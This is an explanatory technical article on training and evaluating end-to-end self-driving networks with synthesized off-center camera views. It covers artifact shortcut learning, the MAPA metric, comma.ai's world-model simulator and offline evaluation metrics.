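In CARLA, Codevilla and colleagues found much smaller differences. An automated driver recorded their training data with a forward camera and two angled side cameras. In a tenth of the data, software briefly pushed the steering off course to record how the driver recovered. The researchers trained networks with and without each of the two additions, the side-camera images and the steering disturbances, and measured how many trips the networks completed.

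| Training data | Trips completed, familiar town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera only | 84% | 4% |
| Forward camera, with disturbances | 80% | 20% |
| Three cameras | 84% | 8% |
| Three cameras, with disturbances | 76% | 4% |

The researchers call the effect of the side cameras "surprisingly minor". Each test consisted of only 25 trips, and in the new town the best result was five completed trips and the worst was one. A difference of a few trips could easily be luck, and tests this small can't rule out a moderate benefit. The tests do show that a network could complete most trips in a familiar town without either addition.

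The contrast with Sim4CV may exist because the CARLA driver actually drove the car, so its ordinary recordings probably contained small errors and corrections. Another possible reason is that many trips failed because of mistakes that off-center views can't fix, such as turning at the wrong moment. Jaeger and colleagues' second camera likewise reduced collisions with poles but not wrong turns.

### Evidence from real recordings and real cars

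Toromanoff and colleagues built a resimulator from their Paris recordings, with the same 1 m limit and six-second penalty that NVIDIA used. They write that a network trained without off-center views can have a lower steering error than one trained with them and still "fail to drive a real car". They give no driving results for such a network. Their baseline was a simulated car that always steered straight ahead.

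| Test recordings | Autonomy when steering straight ahead | Autonomy with the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| City, 56 minutes | 8% | 99.3% |
| Country roads and highways, 39 minutes | 14% | 98.7% |
| Sharp turns, 8 minutes | 0% | 73.7% |

In the city, these scores correspond to about 515 interventions for the baseline, a car that never turns, and four for the network. The baseline's result shows that the test was demanding, but a network trained on ordinary images might also have done far better than the baseline.

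They did separately test removing about 85% of the images with nearly straight steering. Interventions on the sharp turns fell from 21 to 10, but on country roads and highways they rose from about 5 to 11. As with ALVINN's buffer, the balance between straight roads and bends in the training data mattered even for networks trained with off-center views.

The group's first tests on a real car went worse than resimulation had predicted, because the car's camera was calibrated differently from the one used in training. After the researchers corrected this, the car drove on open roads in France and the United States. A version with extra training on a test track completed more than 50 laps without a human taking over.

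A network can also practice in a simulator built from recorded drives. For *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) built VISTA, which uses real recordings to produce new views wherever a simulated car goes. Their network learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with only an occasional reward as feedback. Robohub reports that it drove 10,000 km in simulation before the team put it in a full-size car. It then drove on roads it had never seen and could recover from disorienting positions.

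This network never copied a human driver, so its success reflects the training method as well as the views. A later project, *VISTA 2.0* (2021), used the same group of techniques and added other sensors. Its simulator-trained networks controlled a full-size car more robustly than networks trained only on real-world data. Here too, the simulator changed more than the camera's position, because the networks could practice driving along new paths.

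Recent systems seldom use off-center views alone. *RAP* attributes more robust closed-loop driving to its artificially disturbed paths, but its more than 500,000 redrawn training samples also include scenes from the viewpoints of other cars, so a gain from the whole set can't be assigned to the disturbances. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes networks that learned in simulators built from real driving and then steered cars in driver-assistance products. This is good evidence that synthesized views can be useful on real roads, but it doesn't show how much worse the products would be without them.

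### Why steering error can hide the benefit

Comparing networks on recordings would take far fewer resources than letting them drive, but learning to recover from drift does little to improve a network's score on ordinary recordings.

Codevilla and colleagues' results contain a possible example. For networks that used only the forward camera, adding disturbances to the training data raised the squared steering error in the new town from 0.0066 to 0.0077, but it also raised the share of completed trips from 4% to 20%. Selecting by error alone would have favored the network that completed fewer trips. In the familiar town, however, the network trained with disturbances had a higher error and completed slightly fewer trips.

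Squared error was also an unreliable guide to driving when the researchers compared four levels of regularization, which is meant to stop a network from memorizing its training data. In the familiar town, the network with the lowest squared error completed the fewest trips. Across twelve such comparisons, the network with the lowest error drove best in six.

Other ways of scoring the same recordings predicted completed trips better. Absolute error, which gives less weight to occasional large mistakes, had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of completed trips, compared with 0.39 for squared error. Another score counted the images on which the steering was wrong by more than 10% of the correct angle. On straight roads, where the correct angle is near zero, this counts even small errors, which can cause drift. Its correlation was 0.64, and the best driver had the best score in ten of the twelve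 comparisons.

These improvements did not fully carry over to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the study in CARLA with 82 models on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They used a driving score that penalizes unfinished routes, collisions and other infractions. The 10% score correlated with this driving score at 0.56. A score based only on whether the network steered left, right or straight had the highest correlation in the earlier study, at 0.65, but its correlation here was 0.22.

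Many of the 82 models were the same network saved at different stages of training, or with some of its units randomly switched off while it drove, so the models were not independent. Deliberately weakened networks should be easy to tell from good ones, which makes the low correlations more surprising.

Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on each image, with different units switched off, and calculated how much its answers varied. This raised the correlation to 0.69, about 0.08 higher than the best existing measure they tested. Using several separately trained networks instead raised it to 0.80. They had tuned how much each type of error counted, which may make the result look better than it is. In a test with a small remote-controlled car on a real walkway, plain error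 in steering and speed control predicted the driving score slightly better than their new measure did.

They also found that the NAVSIM score did less well in CARLA than in its original setting, so the high correlation Wang and colleagues found for it may not hold for other networks and simulators.

Some networks do well on recordings because they receive information that is reliable only there. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) notes that models given the car's past motion excel in open loop but do worse in closed loop, probably because they learn shortcuts. One shortcut, which LeCun and colleagues had feared DAVE would learn, is to continue whatever the vehicle is already doing, including the network's own mistakes when it is driving.

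Off-center views can make recordings a better test of driving. In Codevilla and colleagues' study, adding side-camera images raised the correlation of squared error with driving performance to 0.77, a larger improvement than any of the new scoring formulas achieved on forward-camera images. Recordings with steering disturbances but no side cameras raised it to 0.54. NVIDIA went further and ran a resimulation after every pass through the training data to measure how well each version of the network drove, as well as how closely it matched the labels.

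## How can a network cheat with synthetic views?

NVIDIA used the same kind of image warp to train PilotNet and to score it in resimulation. But a warped image differs from a real one in ways that depend on how far the software moved the viewpoint, and a network can learn to measure that difference.

When software makes an off-center view, the perturbation it chooses determines both the recovery label and the synthesis artifact, a trace of image synthesis that a real camera would not produce. For example, a big shift to the right comes with a strong correction to the left and a big, distinctive distortion. During training, the network can therefore get the right answer by measuring the distortion, whether or not it has learned to find the road.

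Real camera images have no such distortion. In training, undistorted images were those whose viewpoint the software had not moved, so their labels contained no correction. A network that relies on the distortion therefore gives a car that has drifted half a meter off center the command for a centered car, and the car keeps drifting as if the network had never trained on off-center views.

Engineers at NVIDIA called this cheating, though it requires no intent. Training reduces the error on the training images using whatever features predict the labels. Pomerleau noticed that his networks tended to rely on "any image feature consistently correlated with the correct steering direction", such as the ditch beside the dirt road. More varied recordings can break the correlation between a ditch and the steering direction, because other roads have no ditch or have one on the other side. But the software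 that generates the synthetic views also creates the correlation between artifacts and labels, so it holds on every road, and more recordings only train the network further to use it.

Networks can cheat this way outside driving too. *WildAnySplat* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from everyday photographs and must ignore temporary objects in front of the scene. Its developers made training images by pasting cut-out objects into clean photographs. Crude pasting left artifacts that the network could easily detect, so it could have found the objects without learning what temporary objects look like.

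### A smear at the edge of the image

ALVINN's artifact came from a strip of missing pixels along one edge of the new image, whose values Pomerleau had to guess. His original rule gave each missing pixel the value of the nearest ground point that the real camera could see. His later rule limited this choice to points straight ahead of or behind the missing one, along the van's original heading.

The camera from the earlier example is 2 m above the ground and has a 42-degree field of view. At a distance of 3 m, it sees 1.15 m of ground to either side. Suppose the new image needs the value of a point 3 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right.

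- Under the original rule, the software copies the value from about 3.1 m ahead and 1.2 m to the right.
- Under the later rule, it copies the value from 3.9 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right.

If a painted line runs parallel to the van 1.2 m to its right, the original rule puts paint in neighboring pixels that should show bare pavement, so the line turns sideways where the real image ends and smears toward the edge of the new one. The later rule extends the line in the correct direction, because road edges and painted lines usually run parallel to the van's heading.

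The smear was an unusually good guide to steering, as the formulas for the warp and the label show. If the camera shifts by s and turns by a small angle θ in the same direction, the empty strip on the row v rows below the horizon is about s·v/h + f·θ columns wide. That row shows the ground at a distance Z = f·h/v, so we can also write the width as

(v/h) · (s + Z·θ)

For small errors, the correction in the recovery label is

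(2/l²) · (s + l·θ)

The width of the strip is proportional to the steering correction on the row where Z equals the lookahead distance l. At 5 miles per hour, with a lookahead of 5.6 m, this is about the fifteenth row below the horizon. Pomerleau's largest shift and his largest rotation each leave a strip between four and five columns wide on that row, and they need nearly the same correction. When a line smears across the strip, the smear shows the strip's width, and the side it appears on gives the direction to steer.

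Pomerleau found that the network learned to steer by the length of the smear and then drove poorly because real images had no smear. To compare the two rules, he trained one network with each on the same recordings of a two-lane road, then measured how far their steering was from the driver's on 100 other real images. The average error was 37% lower with the later rule, at 2.2 output units compared with 3.5 for the original.

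The 100 test images were unaltered, so a network that relied on the smear could not use it. But the images came from ordinary driving, so few would have required a recovery. On a centered image, a network that makes no correction when there is no smear is right. The extra error probably arose because the network had learned less about the road itself and followed bends less accurately. If so, the comparison understates how much the smear harmed recovery.

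The later rule still guesses the pixels in the strip, and on a bend it extends the lines in slightly the wrong direction. It works because its guesses look much more like real pixels.

### Better scores and worse driving

PilotNet's wide recordings left fewer pixels to guess at the edges, and its trouble came from elsewhere in the image.

For years, PilotNet's results in resimulation had matched its driving on real roads, and the group had come to trust them. In mid-2019, the group added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how they sampled the data. The distance between failures in resimulation kept growing, but the car became less stable on the road.

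Bojarski and colleagues got their first clue when some recordings of lane changes ended up in the test set by accident. The networks had learned only to stay in their lane, but in resimulation they made perfect lane changes.

In resimulation, a frame needs no warping, and so has no distortion, when the simulated car is exactly where the recorded car was. The team worked out that their networks were steering along paths that kept the distortion small. These paths follow the recorded car, even across a lane line.

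The group's working method had made this worse. The engineers kept the changes to the network's design and training settings that improved the resimulation score, and a network's reliance on artifacts improves that score. They describe their efforts as gradient descent carried out by people, comparing them to the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network's weights.

### Why every pole leans by the same angle

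The easiest artifact to see is that upright objects lean, because the warp moves a point on a lamppost as if it were on the ground, farther away.

Suppose the point is at height a on a post at distance Z, and the camera is at height h. The point appears f·(h − a)/Z rows below the horizon. If the camera really moved sideways by s, the point would move by f·s/Z columns. The warp moves every pixel on a row by s·v/h columns, which for this point is

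s·v/h = (f·s/Z) · (1 − a/h)

The point therefore moves only the fraction 1 − a/h as far as it should. The foot of the post moves the full distance, a point at half the camera's height moves half as far as it should, and points level with the camera or higher don't move at all. The formula also works below road level. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, the bottom of a ditch half a meter deep moves a third too far.

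The foot of the post is f·h/Z rows below the horizon, and the warp puts it f·s/Z columns out of line with the point level with the camera. Dividing one by the other gives the slope of the lean:

(f·s/Z) / (f·h/Z) = s/h

With square pixels, upright posts lean by the same angle at any distance, and the angle depends only on the shift and the camera's height. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the software shifts the view 0.4 m to the right, every post leans about 15 degrees to the right. Rotating the view doesn't cause this kind of lean. A network could work out the shift from a single post anywhere in the image.

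Bojarski and colleagues also saw cheating without leaning posts, on computer-made images of a perfectly flat world, where the warp's assumption is correct. They conclude that networks can use subtle differences between pixels that people can't see. They don't identify the cause of these differences. Resampling might produce some of them, because a warped image takes its values from positions between the original pixels, which slightly blurs fine detail.

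An image can therefore look right and still contain a trace that a network can use. Common measures of image quality can't rule this out either. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that they often miss subtle distortions in sideways-shifted views that can seriously affect the systems that use the images. The paper instead tests views generated from 1, 2 and 3 m to either side by counting how many traffic signs a detector can still find where a detailed map places them. This is a better check of the geometry, but a view could pass it and still contain the faint traces that NVIDIA's networks used.

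### Why the usual tests missed the fault

A developer would normally check whether a network relies on artifacts by testing it on images held back from training. If the software has shifted those images too, they contain the same artifacts, and a network that relies on them does well. If the images are unaltered, few of them require a steering correction, so they barely test the network's ability to make one.

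Resimulation lets the network drive, but like the shifted images, it doesn't reveal whether the network is steering by the road or by the distortion. A network that steers by the distortion returns to the recorded path, which keeps the simulated car in the lane because the human driver stayed in it. Such a network may even do better than one that steers by the road, since the distortion still shows the offset when snow or glare hides the lane lines.

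An unwarped image from a side camera would be a fairer test. It shows the road from off center, but a network that relied entirely on warping artifacts would give no correction. This test would still be open loop, though, and would cover only the cameras' positions. NVIDIA found a way to detect the fault in resimulation itself, using recordings in which following the human driver was wrong.

### One lane, driven along both edges

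The group recorded the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, with the driver staying close to the left edge of the lane on one drive and close to the right edge of the same lane on the other. They then ran each network in resimulation on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same line through the lane in both runs, while one that steers by the distortion should go left in one and right in the other.

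Bojarski and colleagues named the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and turned the test into a score:

MAPA = ½ · |(y_L − y_avg)/y_HL + (y_R − y_avg)/y_HR| × 100%

- y_L and y_R are the simulated car's average distances from the lane center in the runs based on the left-edge and right-edge recordings.
- y_avg is the average of y_L and y_R.
- y_HL and y_HR are the human driver's average distances from the lane center in the two recordings.

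Distances to the left are positive and distances to the right are negative. In the group's example, the human drives 1 m left of center and then 1 m right of it, and the network follows halfway, at 0.5 m left and 0.5 m right. The average of the network's positions is zero, so the score is

½ · |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = 50%

When the human keeps equally far from the center in both recordings, the score is the distance between the network's two lines divided by the distance between the human's two lines. If the human drives 60 cm to either side, the human's lines are 120 cm apart, so a score of 50% means that the network's lines are 60 cm apart, and a score of 5% means that they are 6 cm apart.

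Subtracting the average removes any constant bias from the score. A network that drives 30 cm left of center in both runs gets 0%, because the recording made no difference to where it drove. The group stresses that a score of 0% doesn't mean a network drives well.

A network that drives exactly like the human was meant to score 100%, but the formula guarantees this only if the human's two offsets are equal. If the human drove 0.8 m to the left and then 0.4 m to the right, a perfect copy would score about 113%. This hardly matters for telling a bad network from a good one.

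### What lane-center labels changed

When PilotNet's labels came from the human driver's path, networks tuned for a high resimulation score often had MAPA scores above 50%. After the group switched to lane-center labels, MAPA scores fell below 5%, and the group reports excellent driving on the road.

To see why the label made such a difference, suppose the road is straight, the driver stays 0.2 m right of the lane center, and the software shifts the view another 0.4 m to the right. The view shows the road from 0.6 m off center, but its distortion corresponds only to the 0.4 m shift.

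| Label | Correct answer | Answer from the distortion | Answer from the lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human path | 0.4 m to the left | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| Lane center | 0.6 m to the left | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |

When the label is the path the human drove, a network can predict it exactly from the distortion in the synthetic view, while a prediction from the lane lines is wrong by the driver's offset from the lane center. Training therefore penalized a network for finding the lane center accurately. If the label is the lane center instead, the network can predict it exactly from the lane lines, and relying on the distortion produces an error equal to the driver's offset, which typically has a standard deviation of 20 cm.

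ALVINN's labels had the same weakness as the human path. Pomerleau's correction depended only on the perturbation, so the network could compute the whole correction from anything in the image that revealed the perturbation, such as the smear.

The drivers' random departures from the center randomized the artifacts, as Bojarski and colleagues explain, but only partly. If the software's shifts had a standard deviation of 40 cm, as estimated earlier for the 2016 version, a network that measured only the distortion would typically be wrong by just 20 cm, eliminating 80% of the squared error. The distortion therefore remains a good clue under the new labels, but a network that finds the lane no longer needs it.

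This suggests that the fault could return where the lane is hard to see. The published test used a highway, where lines are usually clear. On an unmarked or snowy road, a network could still lower its training error by using the distortion. A low MAPA score on the parkway would not rule that out.

The new labels probably also improved driving because they no longer contained the drivers' wandering, so removing the artifact can't explain all of the improvement on real roads. The MAPA score is more specific evidence of the artifact's effect, since cleaner labels alone would not explain why the networks stopped following the human from one side of the lane to the other.

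### Choosing the source camera at random

NVIDIA's random choice of source camera also weakened the link between the distortion and the label. If the cameras are half a meter apart, producing the earlier example's view from 0.4 m right of center means moving the viewpoint 0.4 m right from the center camera, 0.9 m right from the left camera, or 0.1 m left from the right camera. The label is the same each time, but the posts lean by different amounts, and they lean the other way when the source is the right camera.

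With this spacing, choosing a camera at random adds scatter with a standard deviation of about 41 cm to the relationship between distortion and offset, about twice as much as the driver's wandering adds. The random choice also increases the distortion, because the nearest camera would give the least.

The scatter also helps only if the network can't tell which camera took the image. A network that can tell, like the one in NVIDIA's first experiment, could correct for the camera's position and recover the full offset. Bojarski and colleagues claim only that random selection discourages the network from using the distortion, and they don't report a MAPA score for random selection alone.

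### The same fault at comma.ai

The company comma.ai sells a device that steers ordinary cars with its open-source software, openpilot. Its engineers ran into the same fault when they trained networks in a simulator that warped recorded video. A companion article to their 2025 paper, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists the fault among the limits of such simulators. Some artifacts are correlated with the distance between the new viewpoint and the original one, and the driving network uses them to predict what to do next.

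The company had run into this problem in its early work on networks that steer without following detected lane lines. Its simulator treated the whole scene as part of the road surface, and its labels came from the human driver's path. As at NVIDIA, an unwarped image meant the car was on that path. The networks drove well in simulation, but in a real car they always predicted that the car was on the right path and never corrected their mistakes.

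NVIDIA had solved this by changing the labels. comma.ai kept the human path and tried to stop the information about the warp from reaching the part of the network that chose where to drive:

1. The engineers trained a vision network on ordinary, unwarped video to predict the human's path.
2. During this training, they penalized the network for the amount of information in its output.
3. They froze the vision network and trained a second network in the simulator. It received only the vision network's compressed output and learned to predict the path back.

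None of the video in the first step is warped, so sensitivity to warping doesn't help there, and the penalty favors an output without information about warping. The penalty turned out to be necessary, because in the engineers' tests without it, the output still contained information about how the image had been warped.

The method avoids marking lanes by hand, but the strength of the penalty needs care. A penalty that is too weak lets traces of the warp through, while one that is too strong could remove details of the road that the second network needs in order to steer back. The result was good enough for customers to use. According to Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, in March 2021 the company first released a network that could steer well without being told to stay between lane lines. Drivers had to switch it on until July 2022, when it became the default.

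Later, comma.ai stopped assuming that the scene was flat and instead estimated the distance to each part of it. Errors in those estimates still left artifacts, as did filling in areas the original camera couldn't see. To limit these artifacts, the engineers typically kept the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded viewpoint. Even so, according to the company's release notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), any attempt to improve the driving network risked more cheating, which limited what the engineers could change.

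That release uses a network trained in a different kind of simulator, where another neural network generates the video. In 2024, Schäfer expected such a simulator to have "less predictable artifacts", which would make them less useful to a driving network. The release notes go further and claim that a driving network won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator.

The notes support this claim with a general argument about size and report no test like NVIDIA's. A large simulator may well produce artifacts too complicated for a small network to use, but a small network can still use a simple one. ALVINN, which had only about 4,000 connections, used a smeared line. Even a very large simulator would therefore be unsafe to train in if its images contained one simple artifact that varied with the car's distance from the human path.

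## What can replace the flat-ground assumption?

To shift a view sideways, software needs the distance to everything in the image. The flat-ground warp treats every pixel below the horizon as road, even one that shows the side of a truck. Newer methods estimate the distances, rebuild the scene in three dimensions, or train a network to generate the new image without explicit geometry.

### Estimating the distance of every pixel

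The smallest change is to keep the warp but give it a depth map, which holds an estimated distance for every pixel. comma.ai's companion article to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* calls this reprojective simulation. The steps are:

1. Software estimates the distance Z to whatever each pixel shows.
2. It converts the pixel, u columns right of center and v rows below the horizon, into a point in space, X = u·Z/f to the right of the camera and Y = v·Z/f below it.
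3. It calculates where that point lies relative to the imagined camera.
4. It projects the point into the new image. If two points land on the same pixel, the nearer one hides the other.
5. It fills the pixels that no point reached, using earlier frames where they help and guesses elsewhere.

With a depth estimate, poles no longer lean, because a pole's top and foot are at the same distance and shift together. The remaining error comes from the depth estimate itself. In the earlier PilotNet example, a 0.4 m shift with the flat-ground warp left the top of a pole 8.4 pixels out of place. With a depth estimate that is 10% too long, the whole pole is only 0.8 pixels out of place.

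On the road surface, the flat-ground assumption can be more accurate than depth estimates. If the road is flat, the assumption gives exact distances, while a 10% depth error makes the lane lines look as if the car had moved 36 cm instead of 40.

The depth errors and the gaps grow in proportion to the shift. Suppose a van is 10 m ahead and the background is 30 m away. Moving the camera sideways by s meters uncovers a strip of background f·s·(1/10 − 1/30) columns wide. With PilotNet's f of about 210 pixels, that is 7 columns for half a meter, 28 for 2 m and 56 for 4 m, which is more than a quarter of the image's width. Earlier frames may show some of the hidden background, but software has to invent the rest.

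comma.ai's article names two more problems that better distances would not solve. Reflections and pools of light don't move with the surface they appear on, so warped night scenes have noticeable lighting artifacts. The method also treats the scene as fixed. If the simulated car swerves toward a neighboring car, the neighbor carries on as it did in the recording, where nobody swerved.

### comma.ai's first simulator

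comma.ai used reprojection to train the networks that steer in openpilot from version 0.8.15, and those that control speed from version 0.9.0. The network drove a simulated car through recorded video, and the software reprojected each frame to wherever the car had got to. The human driver's recorded path, measured from the simulated position, served as the recovery label. Because geometry determined the viewpoint, each label matched the intended position exactly, even where the picture was poor.

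The engineers' usual limit of 4 m from the recorded viewpoint hardly constrains steering, since a car in its lane rarely needs to be 4 m to one side. It constrains speed more, because a simulated car that drives just 1 m/s faster than the recorded one is 4 m ahead of it after four seconds. The training data therefore contained few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed, and *openpilot 0.11* reports that the resulting networks did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on highways.

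### Rebuilding the street in 3D

A depth map describes the scene from one camera at one moment. Scene reconstruction combines the images from a stretch of driving into one 3D model, which software can render from any position. Two methods are common.

A neural radiance field is a network that stores a single scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs the color and opacity at that point. To produce a pixel, software runs the network at many points along that pixel's line of sight and blends the outputs. Training compares the blended pixels with the recorded images and adjusts the network to make them match.

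Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a huge number of soft-edged colored blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation and opacity. Software projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them from near to far and blends them. Training adjusts the blobs directly.

Both methods blend colors in the same way. If c₁, c₂, c₃ are the colors along a line of sight, nearest first, and α₁, α₂, α₃ are their opacities, the pixel's color is

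c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

If a blob of opacity 0.7 is in front of a blob of opacity 0.5, with a solid wall behind both, the pixel's color is 70% from the first blob, 15% from the second and 15% from the wall.

A radiance field is slow because it runs its network many times for every pixel. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give speed as the advantage of splatting, which matters if a driving network will practice in thousands of scenes. A moving car would smear across a single fixed model, so recent driving systems build one model of the background and another for each vehicle, then place the vehicles using labeled 3D boxes. This also lets the software move other cars to places they never were.

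A reconstruction correctly shows perspective and which objects hide others wherever the recording shows enough of the scene. It has to fill in any surface that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van. A less obvious weakness is that the recording car drove along one line, and many different arrangements of blobs can reproduce the images from that line. The errors in the wrong arrangements are visible only from positions to the side of it. Gao, Chen and colleagues also list dim light and pedestrians, who change shape as they walk, among the things their scenes render badly.

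The quality of images rendered off the recorded path is hard to measure because there is usually no real image from 2 m to the side to compare them with. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.253 on LPIPS, compared with 0.354 for an older splatting method. LPIPS measures visual difference, so lower is better. But the score was calculated on frames held back from the same recorded drives, so it describes quality on the path.

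In their other, more informative test, they ran LTF, a planning network trained only on real images, on both real and rendered images. They measured how well its map of roads, walkways and vehicles overlapped the correct map, and how well it planned.

| Images | Map overlap | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded positions | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, displaced positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

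The network's map overlap fell 8.4 points on rendered images, but only another 0.7 when the view was shifted up to 2 m sideways. ReconDreamer# reports an image-quality score (higher is worse) that looks much worse, roughly quadrupling between the recorded path and 2 m to the side. Both results can be right, because overlap measures what one network could still recognize, and Cao and colleagues had first thrown out badly reconstructed scenes.

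They attribute the large drop in planning performance to the network's lack of training on displaced positions. That seems plausible because the map changed so little. However, the displaced views also show a later moment in each scene, and some artifacts might disturb planning without affecting the map.

### Generating the next image

A world model is a network that predicts what happens next from past observations and a chosen action. In driving, it can take the last few images and a movement of the car and produce the next image. comma.ai's version, as *openpilot 0.11* describes it, works in four steps:

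1. One network compresses a pair of images, from a narrow and a wide camera, from 196,608 numbers to 16,384.
2. A second network, with 2 billion parameters, receives two seconds of compressed frames, the desired movement and a block of random noise.
3. In 15 passes, it turns the noise into the next compressed frame.
4. The first network expands the result into images. The new frame joins the past frames, and the cycle repeats five times per simulated second.

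comma.ai trained the large network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, nearly 600 times as much as the 72 hours behind the first PilotNet paper. One graphics processor generates 12.2 frames per second, more than twice as fast as real time.

A world model can render reflections, night lighting and traffic that responds, because all of these appear in its training video. It can also render views far from the recorded route. NVIDIA gives the example of a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car went straight. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents this freedom as the main advantage over reconstruction, which is limited to what the cameras captured.

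A world model generates the whole image, including the car's position, so it only approximates the requested movement, whereas a geometric simulator puts the camera exactly where the software specifies. To check the result, comma.ai used another network to estimate the movement visible in the generated video and compared it with the command. The match improved substantially after the engineers strengthened the command's influence on each frame. In a published demonstration with shifts of 1 m to either side, the reprojected video serves as the perfect reference.

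The simulator also uses the frames it generates as inputs for later frames, so small flaws can build up and shift its own inputs. To prepare for this, comma.ai varied the noise level the network received in training.

ALVINN's other difficulty also affects the simulator, because a world model trained on good human driving has hardly any examples of bad driving to learn from. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) shows that when such a model is commanded to steer off the road, it can instead produce a video of the car continuing to drive safely. This failure depends less on the car's distance from the path than on how unusual its movement is.

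To fix this, they added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about 4 million clips of real driving. In some of the simulator clips, software picked the steering and speed at random. They then measured how far the path visible in the generated video departed from the requested one, using 540 real scenes from a dataset not used in training.

| Video | Departure from the requested path |
|---|---|
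| Real recording | 0.58 |
| ReSim | 0.86 |
| ReSim without simulator clips | 1.18 |
| Vista, an earlier world model | 1.89 |

Even the real recording shows some error because estimating a path from video is inexact. Excluding that error, the simulator clips removed about half of what remained. But the requested paths in this test all came from human driving. For bad driving, Yang and colleagues had people compare videos, and those people preferred ReSim for both realism and following the command.

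Realistic traffic is also hard to simulate. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, a world model that predicts how vehicles move without producing images. They compared scenes in which it controlled every car with scenes in which one car repeated its recorded drive. In about a quarter of 4,393 scenes, the replayed car made the simulation clearly less realistic. In one, the replayed car stopped as the light turned yellow and the simulated car behind drove into it, so a driving network that practiced there would learn not to stop.

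### A future frame as the target

A generated scene has no human path, so comma.ai's world model also has to supply the recovery label. A second output, which the engineers trained on human paths, predicts the path the car should take. Given only past frames, this output doesn't lead the car back after it drifts, which is the same flaw found in any network trained on good driving.

comma.ai solved this by also giving the world model one second of real video from later in the recording, a technique it calls future anchoring. The later frames show where the human driver ended up, so both the generated images and the predicted path converge on that place. The company demonstrates this by pushing the simulated car half a meter to the left and then letting the world model bring it back.

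The driving network gets only two seconds of past video and has to reproduce the path that the world model chose with access to future frames. Pomerleau's labels described an arc from the van to a point a few seconds ahead. Here, the later frames replace that point, and a learned model of human driving replaces the arc. The label can therefore include slowing for a light or finishing a lane change, but nobody can check it with a formula.

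During this practice, the engineers disturb the steering, add delays and vary the throttle and brakes, so that the network is also exposed to deviations its own driving would not have caused.

comma.ai introduced the new simulator in two stages. Version 0.10, in 2025, took its labels from the world model but still used reprojected images. *openpilot 0.10* mentions that its networks trained on lossily compressed images to prepare them for generated ones. Version 0.11 took both images and labels from the world model.

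The clearest improvement was in speed control, where reprojection had been weakest. The engineers started the simulated car at various speeds on an empty highway, and the new network settled on a suitable speed with much more confidence than its predecessors. On real roads, people running the development version came to prefer letting the network control speed over using openpilot's ordinary cruise control. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because people who install development software are unusual users and their preference is weak evidence about lane keeping. The release notes give no distance between takeovers to compare with PilotNet's 500 km.

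### Testing with views made in advance

Off-path views can also test a network that never trained on them. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark, version 2 of NAVSIM, that checks for recovery without full closed-loop simulation. They call this method pseudo-simulation.

In the first stage, a network receives real images and plans four seconds of driving. Software carries out the plan and records where the car ends up. The second stage uses Gaussian-splatted views, rendered before the test, of the scene four seconds later. The viewpoints form a grid around the human driver's position, spaced every half meter up to 2 m to either side and every 5 m along the road, with headings up to 20 degrees off. The network plans again from each view.

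The views closest to where the first plan ended count most. A view at distance d from that point has the weight

w = e^(−d²/(2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

If d is in meters, a view 0.5 m away counts 29% as much as one at the exact spot, and a view 1 m away counts less than 1%. Failing in places a good network would not have reached therefore barely lowers its score. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

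Cao and colleagues checked the method by comparing its scores for 83 planners with the planners' results in an ordinary closed-loop simulator. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. Each scene needed about 13 plans instead of 80, and the plans could run in parallel.

That is a useful gain, but the 83 planners received maps and vehicle positions directly, without any images, so the comparison supports only the choice of displaced positions and the scoring. Only the separate test with LTF provides evidence that the rendered images are good enough. Cao and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

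Other projects use synthesized views for full closed-loop testing. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines Gaussian splatting with CARLA to recreate a 450 m street in Munich that has parked cars and no lane markings. Waymo (2026) tests its driving software in rare situations using a world model that generates matching camera and lidar data.

### Training on reconstructed streets

In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of view for training. In 100,000 recorded scenes, they moved the car up to 2 m sideways and 20 m forward or back, turned it by up to 20 degrees, and rendered what its cameras would have seen. The surrounding traffic reacted according to simple rules.

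They compared two kinds of label. One was a recovery label in the familiar sense, a human path chosen from a library of about 103,000 because it led back to where the recorded driver had gone. The other came from a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene, which was free to go somewhere else. These are the scores on the difficult part of NAVSIM's new benchmark:

| Network | Real data only | With paths leading back | With planner's paths |
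|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

The recovery method, which simply leads the car back, provided more than half of each gain. The planner's paths did better, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the variety of the paths. However, the planner also yielded 237,000 usable examples, compared with 147,000 from the recovery method, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

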